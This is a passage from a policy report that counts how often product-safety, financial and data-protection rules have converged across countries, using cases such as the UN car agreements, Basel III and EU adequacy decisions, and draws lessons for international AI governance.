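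The AGORA archive has the most detailed coverage of American AI law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that sorted more than 1,000 of the archive's documents by topic. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that merely affect AI, so a measure built on it could miss rules like China's on cybersecurity incidents.

A test of convergence needs distances between jurisdictions at successive dates, and none of these projects appears to publish them. Schwab and colleagues archive versions of their dataset as they revise it. The quickest way to get such a series would be to add the United States and China to that dataset and recode every jurisdiction each year by the same written rules. Two people should code each law separately, since a single disputed code can change the distance between two jurisdictions by 0.08 or more.

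## How often product-safety rules have converged

To judge whether the distances between today's laws will shrink, a forecaster needs to know how earlier efforts to align safety rules turned out. Governments have been trying to do this for ordinary products since the 1950s, and ten attempts in four fields (cars, medicines, medical devices and general goods) left enough of a record to score. In five of them, authorities came to accept each other's tests or inspections, the fourth level of convergence. This took between five and about 23 years, and one of the five has since lapsed.

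### Cars

A United Nations working party on vehicles began in 1952, and several European governments signed an agreement in 1958 that took effect the next year. The first regulations under it came into force in 1960. Countries agree on a technical regulation for one part of a car, such as the headlamps. A manufacturer submits the part to an authority in one country, which tests and approves it. Every other country that applies the regulation can then accept the approval, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* explains. Authorities could trust each other's approvals because they all ran the same written test on a product that stayed the same afterwards. The authority that granted an approval also had to check that the factory kept making the part as approved.

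The United Nations now lists 60 parties to the agreement, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, but each country chooses which regulations to apply. When they joined, Japan accepted five regulations, Andorra eight, and South Korea and Vietnam none. A forecaster who counted signatures would therefore have overestimated convergence.

The United States and China have not joined. The American obstacle is partly legal. In the EU, an authority must approve a car before anyone can sell it, a system called type approval. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars without government approval, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. An American carmaker therefore has no government certificate for a European authority to recognize.

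A second UN agreement, the 1998 *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*, avoids this problem by leaving approvals out. Its 40 parties include the United States, the EU, Japan and China. They write global technical regulations and intend to use them "as a basis for their technical regulations", according to the text published by Macao's Printing Bureau. This is the third level, shared test methods, though each country adopts the methods on its own schedule.

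The first global regulation, on door locks, dates from 2004, and NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, proposed changing its own standard to match. Adoption can be very slow. The parties agreed on a regulation for electric vehicles in 2018, but the US rule adopting it came out in December 2024, and Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration 2025* (2025) records a further delay before it took effect. Parties are supposed to report every year on what they have adopted, but in June 2025 their committee had to ask for these reports again, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement of the global registry* (2025).

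The EU and the United States have twice tried to go further. In 2013 they began discussing cars in talks on a transatlantic trade agreement, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and EU Motor Vehicle Standards* traces to a 2011 working group. An EU negotiating paper published by HotNews (2014) proposed that each side treat the other's technical requirements as equal to its own, but ruled out recognizing each other's approval systems because they were too different. The talks stopped in 2016 without an agreement.

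The idea returned in August 2025, when the two sides said in the European Commission's *Joint Statement United States European Union framework agreement* (2025) that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. Digital Journal noted that the text was non-binding. Safety campaigners objected, and ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025) points to European requirements such as automated emergency braking. Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety* (2025) reports that an earlier study commissioned by the car industry found European models on average 33 percent safer than American ones in common front-side crashes, measured by the risk of serious injury.

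The next dispute was over individual approvals, which let a country admit unusual vehicles case by case. Large American pickup trucks enter Europe this way. In December 2025 American carmakers complained that a draft EU revision left out US safety standards. The two sides had not yet agreed on mutual recognition, and the Commission told WardsAuto that its rules would reflect it once they did. In April 2026 the US ambassador said the revision could endanger the trade deal, according to *EU rules draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026).

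President Trump then threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars unless the EU completed the deal by July 4, and the European Parliament approved the tariff part in June (Huang, 2026, *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards*). On safety rules, the European Commission's *EU-US trade deal* promises only "working together on car standards". The pressure changed tariffs within months, but no agreement on recognizing crash tests appears to have followed.

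U.S. and EU vehicle safety rules both keep changing. On June 3, 2026, NHTSA published 14 rules removing text it considered obsolete, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). In November, European Parliament committees backed new requirements, including a system that detects a child left in a car, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

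### Medicines

Drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990. Its first common guidelines on how to test medicines came out in 1993. A 1996 guideline on clinical trials set shared rules for matters such as consent and record-keeping, so that a regulator could rely on a trial done abroad. China's regulator joined in 2017.

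ICH reached the third level in three years, faster than any other attempt described here. A company can now run a trial once and send the results to several regulators, but each regulator still reads the evidence itself and sometimes reaches a different decision. ICH probably moved this quickly because companies saved a great deal of money and no government gave up its power to refuse a drug.

Factory inspections took much longer to converge, because one government has to rely on another's officials. Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, records and quality control. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but the arrangement was "never fully implemented", according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

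The EU and US started again in May 2014, when teams began auditing each other's inspection systems (CAI's *EU & US MRA Fully Operational*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately. Recognition took effect in November 2017 for a first group that included France and Italy. Germany was not added until June 2019, and Slovakia was the last, on July 11, 2019. The FDA's assessments took five years (Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*).

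European importers could then stop retesting medicines that had been made and tested in the United States. Veterinary medicines went through a separate assessment, which ended only in May 2026. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines, and both sides may still inspect any factory themselves. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.

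EU and US inspectors had a practical reason to persist with mutual recognition. About 40 percent of finished medicines sold in the EU came from overseas, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*, and 80 percent of the manufacturers of their active ingredients were outside the EU. An inspector who doesn't have to visit a good factory in New Jersey can visit a doubtful one elsewhere. The two sides came to trust each other by watching each other's inspectors work, and neither had to adopt the other's rules.

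### Medical devices

Medical device regulators started a harmonization group in 1992, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) replaced it in 2011. Its members include the United States, the EU, Japan and China. The forum writes guidance that members may adopt or ignore, so most of its work falls between shared duties and shared methods.

One of its projects, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, went further. Several members began designing it in 2012, piloted it in 2014 and fully launched it in 2017. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States take part. An independent firm audits a manufacturer once, against an international standard for quality management (ISO 13485) and each country's extra requirements. The regulators jointly assess the audit firms, and each uses the same audit report. Canada has required these audits for most devices since 2019, and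 the FDA accepts them in place of its routine inspections.

This is the fourth level, but only for audits of companies. Each regulator still decides for itself whether a device is safe enough to sell. The arrangement also came before regulators fully agreed on the rules, since the FDA did not base its own quality requirements on ISO 13485 until February 2026.

From 2002, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices. This ended on May 26, 2021, when a new EU device law replaced the one their agreement covered. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) explains that the EU would not update the agreement without a deal on Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU, which the two had been negotiating since 2014. The Swiss government ended those negotiations, also on May 26.

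The EU stopped recognizing Swiss medical device certificates for reasons that had little to do with safety. Switzerland had rewritten its device law to match the EU's, and the wider Swiss-EU deal had no direct relation to device regulation, according to Mondaq's *Trends and Developments*. Swiss manufacturers nevertheless needed a certificate from a body inside the EU for new medium- and high-risk devices, and existing Swiss certificates were no longer valid there. The EU had offered to accept existing certificates until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree in time. Recognition for diagnostic tests lapsed a year after recognition for other devices, according to *Swiss mutual recognition agreement with EU for IVDs lapses* (McCarty, 2022). In December 2024, negotiators finished a new package of agreements that would restore recognition once both sides ratify it.

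Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates anyway, because its hospitals needed medical devices. A small market can't easily turn away products that a large neighbor has approved. According to the American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group, some Australian car design rules have also long accepted American standards as an alternative, one of them since 2005.

### General goods

By the mid-1990s, large companies on both sides of the Atlantic saw differing regulation as the most serious barrier to transatlantic trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation*. The EU and the United States negotiated from around 1994 to June 1997. The resulting text, NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), has a general framework and six annexes covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with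 others), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices.

The agreement left both sides' rules as they were. It allowed a laboratory in Ohio to test a radio against European rules and a laboratory in Munich to test one against American rules. A manufacturer still had to meet two sets of requirements but could do all the testing at home, so the fourth level of convergence doesn't always require the third.

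The annexes fared very differently:

- Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility came to work by about 2001. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, from the US trade representative's office, shows the joint committee adding approved laboratories to both.
- Medicines factories had to wait for the new start that led to recognition in 2017.
- Electrical safety failed. The US workplace-safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories through its own program, and the EU suspended the annex in the early 2000s.
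- Medical devices, the longest annex, never came into use. It would have covered both factory inspections and evaluations of products before sale, according to the Federal Register (1998).
- The record for recreational boats is unclear.

Radio equipment was easier to test consistently than most products because two laboratories with calibrated instruments will measure nearly the same signal, and an accreditation body can check the instruments. The telecommunications regulators also didn't mind who did the measuring. The FDA and the workplace-safety agency considered approving products or testers their own job, and their annexes either failed or took two decades.

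In August 2025 the United States and the EU agreed to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity, with aligned standards. Cybersecurity is closer to AI than the subjects of earlier attempts. German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025) says American bodies could already carry out cybersecurity checks on products bound for the EU. An agreement would suggest that recognition can extend to products that change with every software update.

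### Counting the cases

The table scores each attempt by the highest level it reached in practice. Years are counted from the first formal talks to first use. A 2 means both sides already required safe products and the attempt added nothing lasting. The telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes share a row because they came into use together. The table omits boats.

| Attempt | First talks | First use | Years | Highest level | Reversals |
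|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN car agreement of 1958 | 1952 | 1960 | 8 | 4 | None |
| UN car agreement of 1998 | 1998 (signing) | 2004 | At least 6 | 3 | None |
| EU–US car standards | 2013 | Not yet | 13 so far | 2 | Talks stopped in 2016, new pledge in 2025 |
| ICH drug-testing guidelines | 1990 | 1993 | 3 | 3 | None |
| EU–US drug-factory inspections | About 1994 | 2017 | About 23 | 4 | Stalled until 2014 |
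| Single audit of device makers | 2012 | 2017 | 5 | 4 | None |
| EU–Swiss medical devices | 1994 | 2002 | 8 | 4 | Lapsed in 2021 and 2022 |
| EU–US telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes | About 1994 | About 2001 | About 7 | 4 | None |
| EU–US electrical safety annex | About 1994 | Never | – | 2 | EU suspended it |
| EU–US medical device annex | About 1994 | Never | – | 2 | Abandoned |

Seven of the ten attempts reached at least the third level. Five reached the fourth, four of them within ten years, so the base rate for mutual recognition within a decade of first talks is 40 percent. The rate is much lower for shorter periods, as only the single audit program reached the fourth level within six years. The AI institutes began their network in November 2024, so 2030 will be its sixth year. Of the five attempts between the EU and the United States, two reached the fourth level, only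 one of them within ten years.

Some of the start dates are debatable. The single audit for devices would have taken 25 years instead of 5 if counted from 1992, when device regulators began meeting. Drug-factory inspections would have taken 3 years instead of 23 if counted from the second attempt in 2014. The first change would lower the ten-year rate to three in ten, and the second would raise it to five in ten. The six-year rate could range from zero to two in ten.

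Ten cases are also very few. Even if they were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 40 percent would run from about 17 to 69 percent. They aren't independent, because four come from one agreement and the EU took part in nearly all the others.

The choice of cases probably makes recognition look easier than it is. All ten come from fields where governments had opened formal talks and left documents, so countries that never began talks are missing. Failed arrangements are also harder to find, because they often leave no records, while successful ones leave lists of approved laboratories. The rate therefore applies only to pairs of governments that have started negotiating, and doesn't cover the United States and China on frontier models.

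Other omitted agreements would raise the rate for countries on good terms. In 1998 the EU was also concluding recognition agreements with Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Council of the EU, 1998), and at least some of these came into use. A fair sample would start from every recognition agreement that governments have proposed, but nobody seems to have compiled such a list. How much weight to give product safety relative to finance and data protection is a question for the forecasts.

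None of the ten obliges the United States and China to accept each other's results. Both countries belong to the 1998 car agreement, ICH and the device regulators' forum, but all three leave each government to make its own decisions. On this record, a forecaster should expect nothing above the third level between them.

### What carries over to AI models

Frontier AI has two of the features that helped product-safety rules converge. A handful of companies build nearly all the leading models, and they sell the same model almost everywhere, so they would gain from a single test, as drug companies did from ICH. A few companies can also agree on a test format more easily than thousands can.

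But having few producers weakens the case for recognition. Drug inspectors persisted with it because they had more factories than they could visit. An AI institute has perhaps a few dozen important models a year to test, and if it can get access to them, it saves little by relying on a foreign institute. Smaller institutes that can't run such tests would gain the most from recognition.

The speed of change is a bigger problem. The United States took more than six years to adopt the global regulation on electric vehicles. An AI developer will replace its leading model many times in that period, so an approval for one model would soon be obsolete. Governments could instead accept each other's audits of AI developers, just as the drug-factory and single-audit arrangements recognize inspectors and auditors, who change slowly. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, so it could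 in principle accept an auditor that the EU also trusts. However, Illinois auditors need not test the model itself.

AI safety also has no settled test. Two laboratories measuring a product's radio interference get nearly the same number, whereas three AI institutes at first disagreed even on one model's score in school math. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons depend more on the testers' skill than math tests do.

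Secrecy rules out using the method that worked for drug factories, in which officials spent years inside each other's inspectorates, for AI testing. Product regulators also kept trade secrets, but nobody treated a factory inspection as weapons intelligence. The US government could show its classified cyber tests to British officials far more easily than to officials from all 27 EU countries.

The American state laws also resemble US car rules. California does not certify models, so the EU would have no state approval to recognize. Federal testing by CAISI does produce a government result, but the EU could accept it only if the US government shared it.

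Smaller countries can recognize foreign testing unilaterally. Switzerland accepts European device certificates even though the EU doesn't reciprocate, and a government without its own AI testing institute could likewise rely on British or American results. Forecasters should specify in advance whether this one-way recognition counts as convergence.

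## How often financial rules have converged

Financial regulators from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, measure banks by a common method and publish grades on how closely each jurisdiction has adopted it, though no treaty requires them to. Seven of eight attempts to align financial rules reached at least the third level of convergence, shared methods. Three reached the fourth, acceptance of another country's results, all within six years. This acceptance came faster than it did for products, mostly because one side could grant it alone, which also makes it easy to withdraw.

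### How the Basel accords work

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its members cover 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). They agree on minimum rules for capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything.

The Basel rules weight each loan by its risk. A bank that has lent €600 million to companies at a weight of 100 percent and €400 million in mortgages at 50 percent has risk-weighted assets of 600 + 200 = €800 million. At the basic minimum of 8 percent, it needs €64 million of capital. Large banks may calculate the weights with their own models, which tends to produce lower figures. The final Basel III package, agreed in December 2017, therefore sets an output floor, which keeps a bank's modelled risk-weighted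 assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. If this bank's model produced €500 million, the floor would raise it to €580 million.

The Basel Committee's decisions "have no legal force", according to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so each member has to write the standards into its own law. Members mostly do, partly because if a country's rules are weak, other countries may restrict its banks or investors may charge them more.

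Since 2012, Basel Committee members have also had to submit their rules to review by other members. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other members then compares its rules with the Basel text line by line and estimates how much each deviation matters, using banks that hold at least 60 percent of the relevant assets. A separate team checks the draft before the Committee approves and publishes it. Changes to the law count if the country makes them by a cut-off date ten to twelve weeks before publication, which gives a government time to fix the problems behind a poor draft grade.

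### The grades

The first round of reviews, on capital rules, ended in 2016. Fifteen members, including China and Russia, were compliant, and three (the United States, South Korea and Indonesia) were largely compliant, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020). The reviewers graded the nine members from the EU together as "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, mainly because the EU had exempted banks' derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments from one of the new capital charges. The Committee has since renamed that grade "partially non-compliant".

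Fifteen of 27 members is 56 percent, but if the EU counts once, fifteen of nineteen is 79 percent.

Peer reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations from the Basel text in members' capital rules, and members corrected most of them before the reviews ended. This is good evidence that peer review changes laws. It is weaker evidence about how banks behave, because the review handbook excludes choices that the Basel text leaves to national authorities, as well as supervision and enforcement, so a country can get the top grade for a rule that its supervisors seldom enforce.

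Later rounds covered long-term funding and large exposures (how much a bank may lend to one borrower). The last reports, in December 2025, found Britain largely compliant on both (Basel Committee, 2025).

### The final package, late and altered

Basel Committee members had promised to apply the final Basel III rules from January 2022, but in March 2020 they postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The three largest Western jurisdictions missed the new date by years.

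| Jurisdiction | Most of the package applies from | Delay after January 2023 | Market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 | 2 years | Postponed twice, most recently to January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | 4 years | January 2027, with banks' own models from January 2028 |
| United States | Mid-2027 at the earliest | About 4½ years | With the rest |

The American proposals went from raising capital requirements to lowering them. A 2023 proposal would have raised the highest-quality capital that affected banks must hold by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 plan cut the increase to 9 percent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The March 2026 version would lower requirements for the largest banks by 2.4 percent (Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame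 Proposal*, 2026). It also raised the asset threshold for the full package from $100 billion to $700 billion (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the departures from the Basel text modest. One of them makes the American rules stricter by stopping banks from using their own models for credit risk. But Bowman said that if the Basel Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part (Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*). On December 1 she told Congress that the Fed should finish the rules that month (Schroeder (2026), *Bowman*). They would take effect two quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

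Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares the EU, British and American versions of the standard in eight areas and calls the result "fragmented implementation". But the three stayed fairly close to one another on one important point, loans to companies without credit ratings, even as they departed from the standard. The Basel text normally gives these loans a risk weight of 100 percent. In countries that don't use ratings, it allows 65 percent for a sound company, but only if the company has securities listed on an exchange. All three decided that this was too harsh on sound private firms and lowered the weight, the EU temporarily.

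By the end of September 2026, 47 percent of Basel Committee members had finished applying the Basel III package. About 85 percent applied the new credit-risk rules and the output floor, but only a little over 40 percent applied the market-risk rules, according to the Committee. A year earlier, about a third had finished, and Turkey and India had none of the revised rules fully in effect (*Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025)). The apparent progress is mostly due to a difference in how members were counted. The 2025 figure seems to count each EU country as a member, while 47 percent is consistent with nine of nineteen members, counting the EU once and leaving out Russia. Only one more jurisdiction put the market-risk rules into effect during the year. Reviewers don't expect to publish grades for the EU and the United States on the revised risk weights until the second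 quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after the agreement.

### Two accounting systems that accept each other

In 1993 Daimler-Benz became the first German company to list its shares in New York. Its results for a single year showed a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under American ones. Such differences made it hard for investors to compare companies across borders.

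An international committee began writing common accounting standards in 1973. Its successor's standards, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), spread quickly after the EU required listed companies to use them from 2005. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most listed companies. China rewrote its own standards to resemble them closely but didn't adopt them outright.

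The United States kept its own standards. In 2002, in Norwalk, Connecticut, the American standard-setter and its international counterpart pledged to make their two sets compatible. They produced a nearly identical rule on revenue in 2014. Their rules on leases and bad loans still differ, even though the G20 asked them after the 2008 crisis to agree on a single set of standards by 2011. When American banks make a loan, they must record all the losses they expect over its life, while banks under IFRS start with the losses they expect from defaults in the next twelve months.

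American and European regulators accepted each other's accounting standards anyway. Foreign companies listed in America used to publish a reconciliation, a statement showing what their results would have been under American rules. In December 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped that requirement for companies using IFRS exactly as the international board issues them, and the EU accepted American accounts from 2009. The SEC required only that the foreign standards be good enough and that nobody alter them locally. It can also withdraw its acceptance. In September 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that it might have to reconsider if the international board's funding became unstable.

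### Equivalence and the clearing-house dispute

The EU handles foreign financial rules mainly through equivalence decisions. The European Commission judges whether another country's rules achieve the same results as the EU's. If it decides they do, EU firms can rely on institutions that the other country supervises. The Commission can make and reverse these decisions on its own.

Clearing houses were the hardest case. They stand between the buyer and seller of a derivative so that each still gets paid if the other fails, and they collect a deposit, called margin, from both. After 2008 the G20 countries agreed to push standard derivatives through clearing houses. A 2012 EU law let European banks treat a foreign clearing house as safe only if the European Commission had found its home country's rules equivalent to the EU's. Without that decision, European banks using the Chicago clearing house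 CME would have faced far higher capital charges.

For futures and similar contracts, the EU required margin to cover two days of price movements. The US required only one day, but collected it on every customer's position separately, while European clearing houses could offset one customer's position against another's. Each side could therefore argue that its own rule was safer. American regulators also supervised European clearing houses directly, which the EU disliked. The two sides announced a "path forward" in July 2013 but did not reach a deal until February 2016. The European Commission issued its decision that March, with conditions that included two-day margin on some positions, and the EU recognized CME in June. In the meantime, the EU had repeatedly postponed the capital charges.

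The two allies had the same goal and had made the same G20 promise, but they took about three years from the start of formal talks to settle a dispute that was largely about one number. They probably settled because failure would have cost European banks a great deal, and everyone could calculate how much.

Having the same rules does not guarantee recognition either. When Britain left the EU, its clearing houses followed EU law almost word for word. But the Commission wants more of that business inside the EU, so it gave them only temporary equivalence, which it has extended to June 2028. Swiss stock exchanges lost equivalence in June 2019, in the dispute over Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU that later ended recognition of its medical devices. In July 2019 the Commission also withdrew equivalence for credit-rating rules from Canada, Australia, Brazil, Argentina and Singapore,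 because EU law had become stricter and theirs had not kept up.

### A common form for incidents

Banks that suffer a cyberattack or system failure often have to report it to several regulators on different forms. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, published a common form, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It has roughly a hundred fields, about half of them optional, and a machine-readable version. A bank can update the same report as it learns more.

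The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) is voluntary and does not change reporting deadlines. An EU bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, while an American bank has 36 hours after determining that a serious one has occurred. FIRE also came out three months after the EU's own template took effect. British regulators said they had drafted their incident rules with FIRE in mind, but no major jurisdiction appears to have replaced its own form with it. The OECD published a form for AI incidents before California wrote its reporting rules, but California still created its own.

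### What crises changed, and for how long

In June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of the New York trading day. Its trading partners had already paid it in marks and never received the dollars they were owed. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee later that year, and in 1975 it agreed how to divide the supervision of banks' foreign offices. The committee did not agree on a common capital minimum until 1988. By then Latin American governments had defaulted on loans from large banks, and the United States and Britain had agreed on a joint standard in 1987, which pushed Japan and the others to negotiate.

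After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Committee agreed the main part of Basel III in a little over two years. Members' commitment began to weaken within five. The EU adopted its exemption for derivatives in 2013, and in 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold for the strictest bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. What countries had enacted by then mostly survived. In 2020 all 27 members had the capital and short-term liquidity rules in force, which had been due in 2013 and 2015. Only twelve had the long-term funding rule, due in 2018. (The later rule had also had less time, and nine of the fifteen stragglers were EU members moving together.)

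The March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse influenced regulation for a shorter time. The Committee published a report on lessons from the failures but no new capital standard. American regulators published their strict proposal in July 2023 and retreated from it in September 2024. The 2023 proposal would have applied in full to a bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size, about $200 billion in assets, but the March 2026 version would not. Bank lobbying and a change of administration contributed to the reversal, along with the passage of time.

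Three crises are too few to establish a firm pattern, but they suggest that regulators have about two years to agree and about five to get an agreement into law before national exceptions multiply. Rules can also diverge after a crisis, as those on bad loans did after 2008.

### Counting the cases

The table scores financial attempts in the same way as the product-safety ones. For IFRS, first use means the EU's requirement of 2005.

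| Attempt | First talks | First use | Years | Highest level | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Basel accord | Early 1980s | 1992 | About 10 | 3 | None |
| Basel II | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | 3 | US applied it only to its largest banks |
| Basel III | 2009 | 2013 | 4 | 3 | Final part late and altered |
| IFRS as a common standard | 1973 | 2005 | 32 | 3 | None |
| US acceptance of IFRS accounts | 2002 | 2008 | 6 | 4 | None, but merging the standards stalled |
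| EU–US clearing houses | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | 4 | None |
| EU–Swiss stock exchanges | By 2017 | 2018 | About 1 | 4 | Lapsed in 2019 |
| FIRE | 2022 | Not yet | 4 so far | 2 | None |

Three of eight attempts to align financial rules led to mutual recognition or its one-sided equivalent within ten years (38 percent), compared with 40 percent for product safety. With only eight cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the financial rate is about 14 to 69 percent. All three successes came within six years, so the six-year rate is also three in eight, compared with one in ten for products. Across both sets, four of eighteen attempts succeeded within six years (22 percent). That falls to three of eighteen (17 percent) if the Swiss exchanges don't count as a success because their recognition lapsed.

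Some scores could reasonably be different. Many countries let a foreign bank's branch rely on the capital its parent holds at home, so a generous scorer could give the Basel accords a 4. The EU has also made well over 200 equivalence decisions, most of them on narrow subjects and with little dispute. Counting each one would make the rate much higher, but nobody publishes a list of the requests the Commission refused or left unanswered.

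The Basel record is more encouraging about shared methods than any of the product cases, because China and the United States both let foreigners review their rules line by line. The capital ratio made this possible, since supervisors everywhere accept it as a rough measure of danger, and frontier AI has no comparable number. The AI institutes also don't grade one another's rules, and China is outside their network. Countries could still review one another's AI laws without a shared test, because Basel's reviewers compare legal texts and never examine how a bank is supervised.

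## How data-protection rules spread without becoming one system

Data-protection law limits what companies and governments may do with information about people. Far more countries have such a law than apply the common standards for banks or cars, mostly because governments copied one another's laws without negotiating. Governments accept one another's protections much less often. The EU accepts the protection in only about a tenth of the other countries that have such a law, and its highest court has annulled two such arrangements with the United States.

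### From one country to 172

Sweden passed the first national data-protection law in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who surveys these laws every two years, counted 76 countries that had one in 2011, as Swift (2023) reported in *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*. By March 2025 there were 172, according to Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

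The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found a lower count of 144 countries at about the same time, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Its count is probably lower because it included only comprehensive laws already in effect. The United States has state privacy laws but no general federal one.

The main model for national data-protection laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive in May 2018. Greenleaf told Swift that 42 countries had passed laws since 2017, almost all of them strongly influenced by the GDPR, but that the parts they copied varied widely. Countries also keep revising their laws, and in *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025), Greenleaf concluded for the first time that these revisions now matter more than new countries adopting such laws.

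### What other countries copied

Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues coded 21 laws, mostly from G20 members, and interviewed 70 legal experts (*Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance*, 2026).

| Feature | Laws that include it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Consent as a ground for using data | 21 |
| Rights to see, correct and erase one's data | 21 |
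| A data-protection authority | 21 |
| Duty to give notice of a data breach | 20 |
| Data protection officers inside organizations | 17 |
| A company's "legitimate interest" as a ground for using data | 12 |
| Right not to be subject to purely automated decisions | 11 |
| Right to take one's data to another service (portability) | 8 |

The most widespread features are mostly older than the GDPR. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines already included access and correction. Portability was new in the GDPR, and few countries have adopted it. A forecaster who credited the GDPR with all the similarity would therefore overstate its influence. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues also took their coding categories largely from the GDPR, which may exaggerate the similarity.

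Laws with similar wording can differ in substance. All 21 laws let people have data erased, but the GDPR's "right to be forgotten" also covers information that others have already made public. A Latin American lawyer told the researchers that people there would regard this as censorship. In seven of the laws, consent is the normal ground for using data and companies must justify using any other, whereas the GDPR treats all its grounds equally.

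### Adequacy: how the EU recognizes other countries' laws

The European Commission can declare that another country's data protection is adequate. *GDPR as Global Data Protection Regulation* explains that this means "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. European companies can then send personal data there almost as freely as within the EU. Without such a decision, they usually have to sign standard contracts with the recipient and check that local law doesn't undermine those contracts. As with the EU's equivalence decisions in finance, the Commission makes the finding alone and can withdraw it.

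The Commission had recognized 14 jurisdictions by August 2022, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It added the United States in 2023 and Brazil in 2026, for a total of at least 16. Four of these are small territories (Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands), and the American decision covers only companies that sign up. The GDPR applies directly in 30 of Greenleaf's 172 countries, and the 16 recognized jurisdictions equal about 11 percent of the other 142.

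Japan received an EU adequacy decision in January 2019, two years after formal talks began, and recognized the EU in return. Before the decision, it adopted supplementary rules that give European data extra protection. South Korea also began talks in 2017 but waited until December 2021 for its decision, partly because it had to make its regulator independent. Brazil waited more than seven years after passing a law modeled closely on the GDPR.

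A country doesn't need to copy the GDPR for the EU to recognize its data protection as adequate. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues note that Japan's law contains no direct right to withdraw consent and that Argentina's sets no procedure for reporting breaches. The EU recognizes both countries, and has recognized Argentina since 2003. Indonesia copied the GDPR's breach deadline but has no adequacy decision. Similar legal duties are therefore a poor guide to which countries the EU will recognize.

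### Three arrangements with the United States

Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish those that broke the promise. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data US intelligence agencies were collecting, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's data transfers to the US. The EU's Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in October 2015. Its replacement, the Privacy Shield, lasted from July 2016 until the same court annulled it in July 2020. Both times, the court objected that US surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

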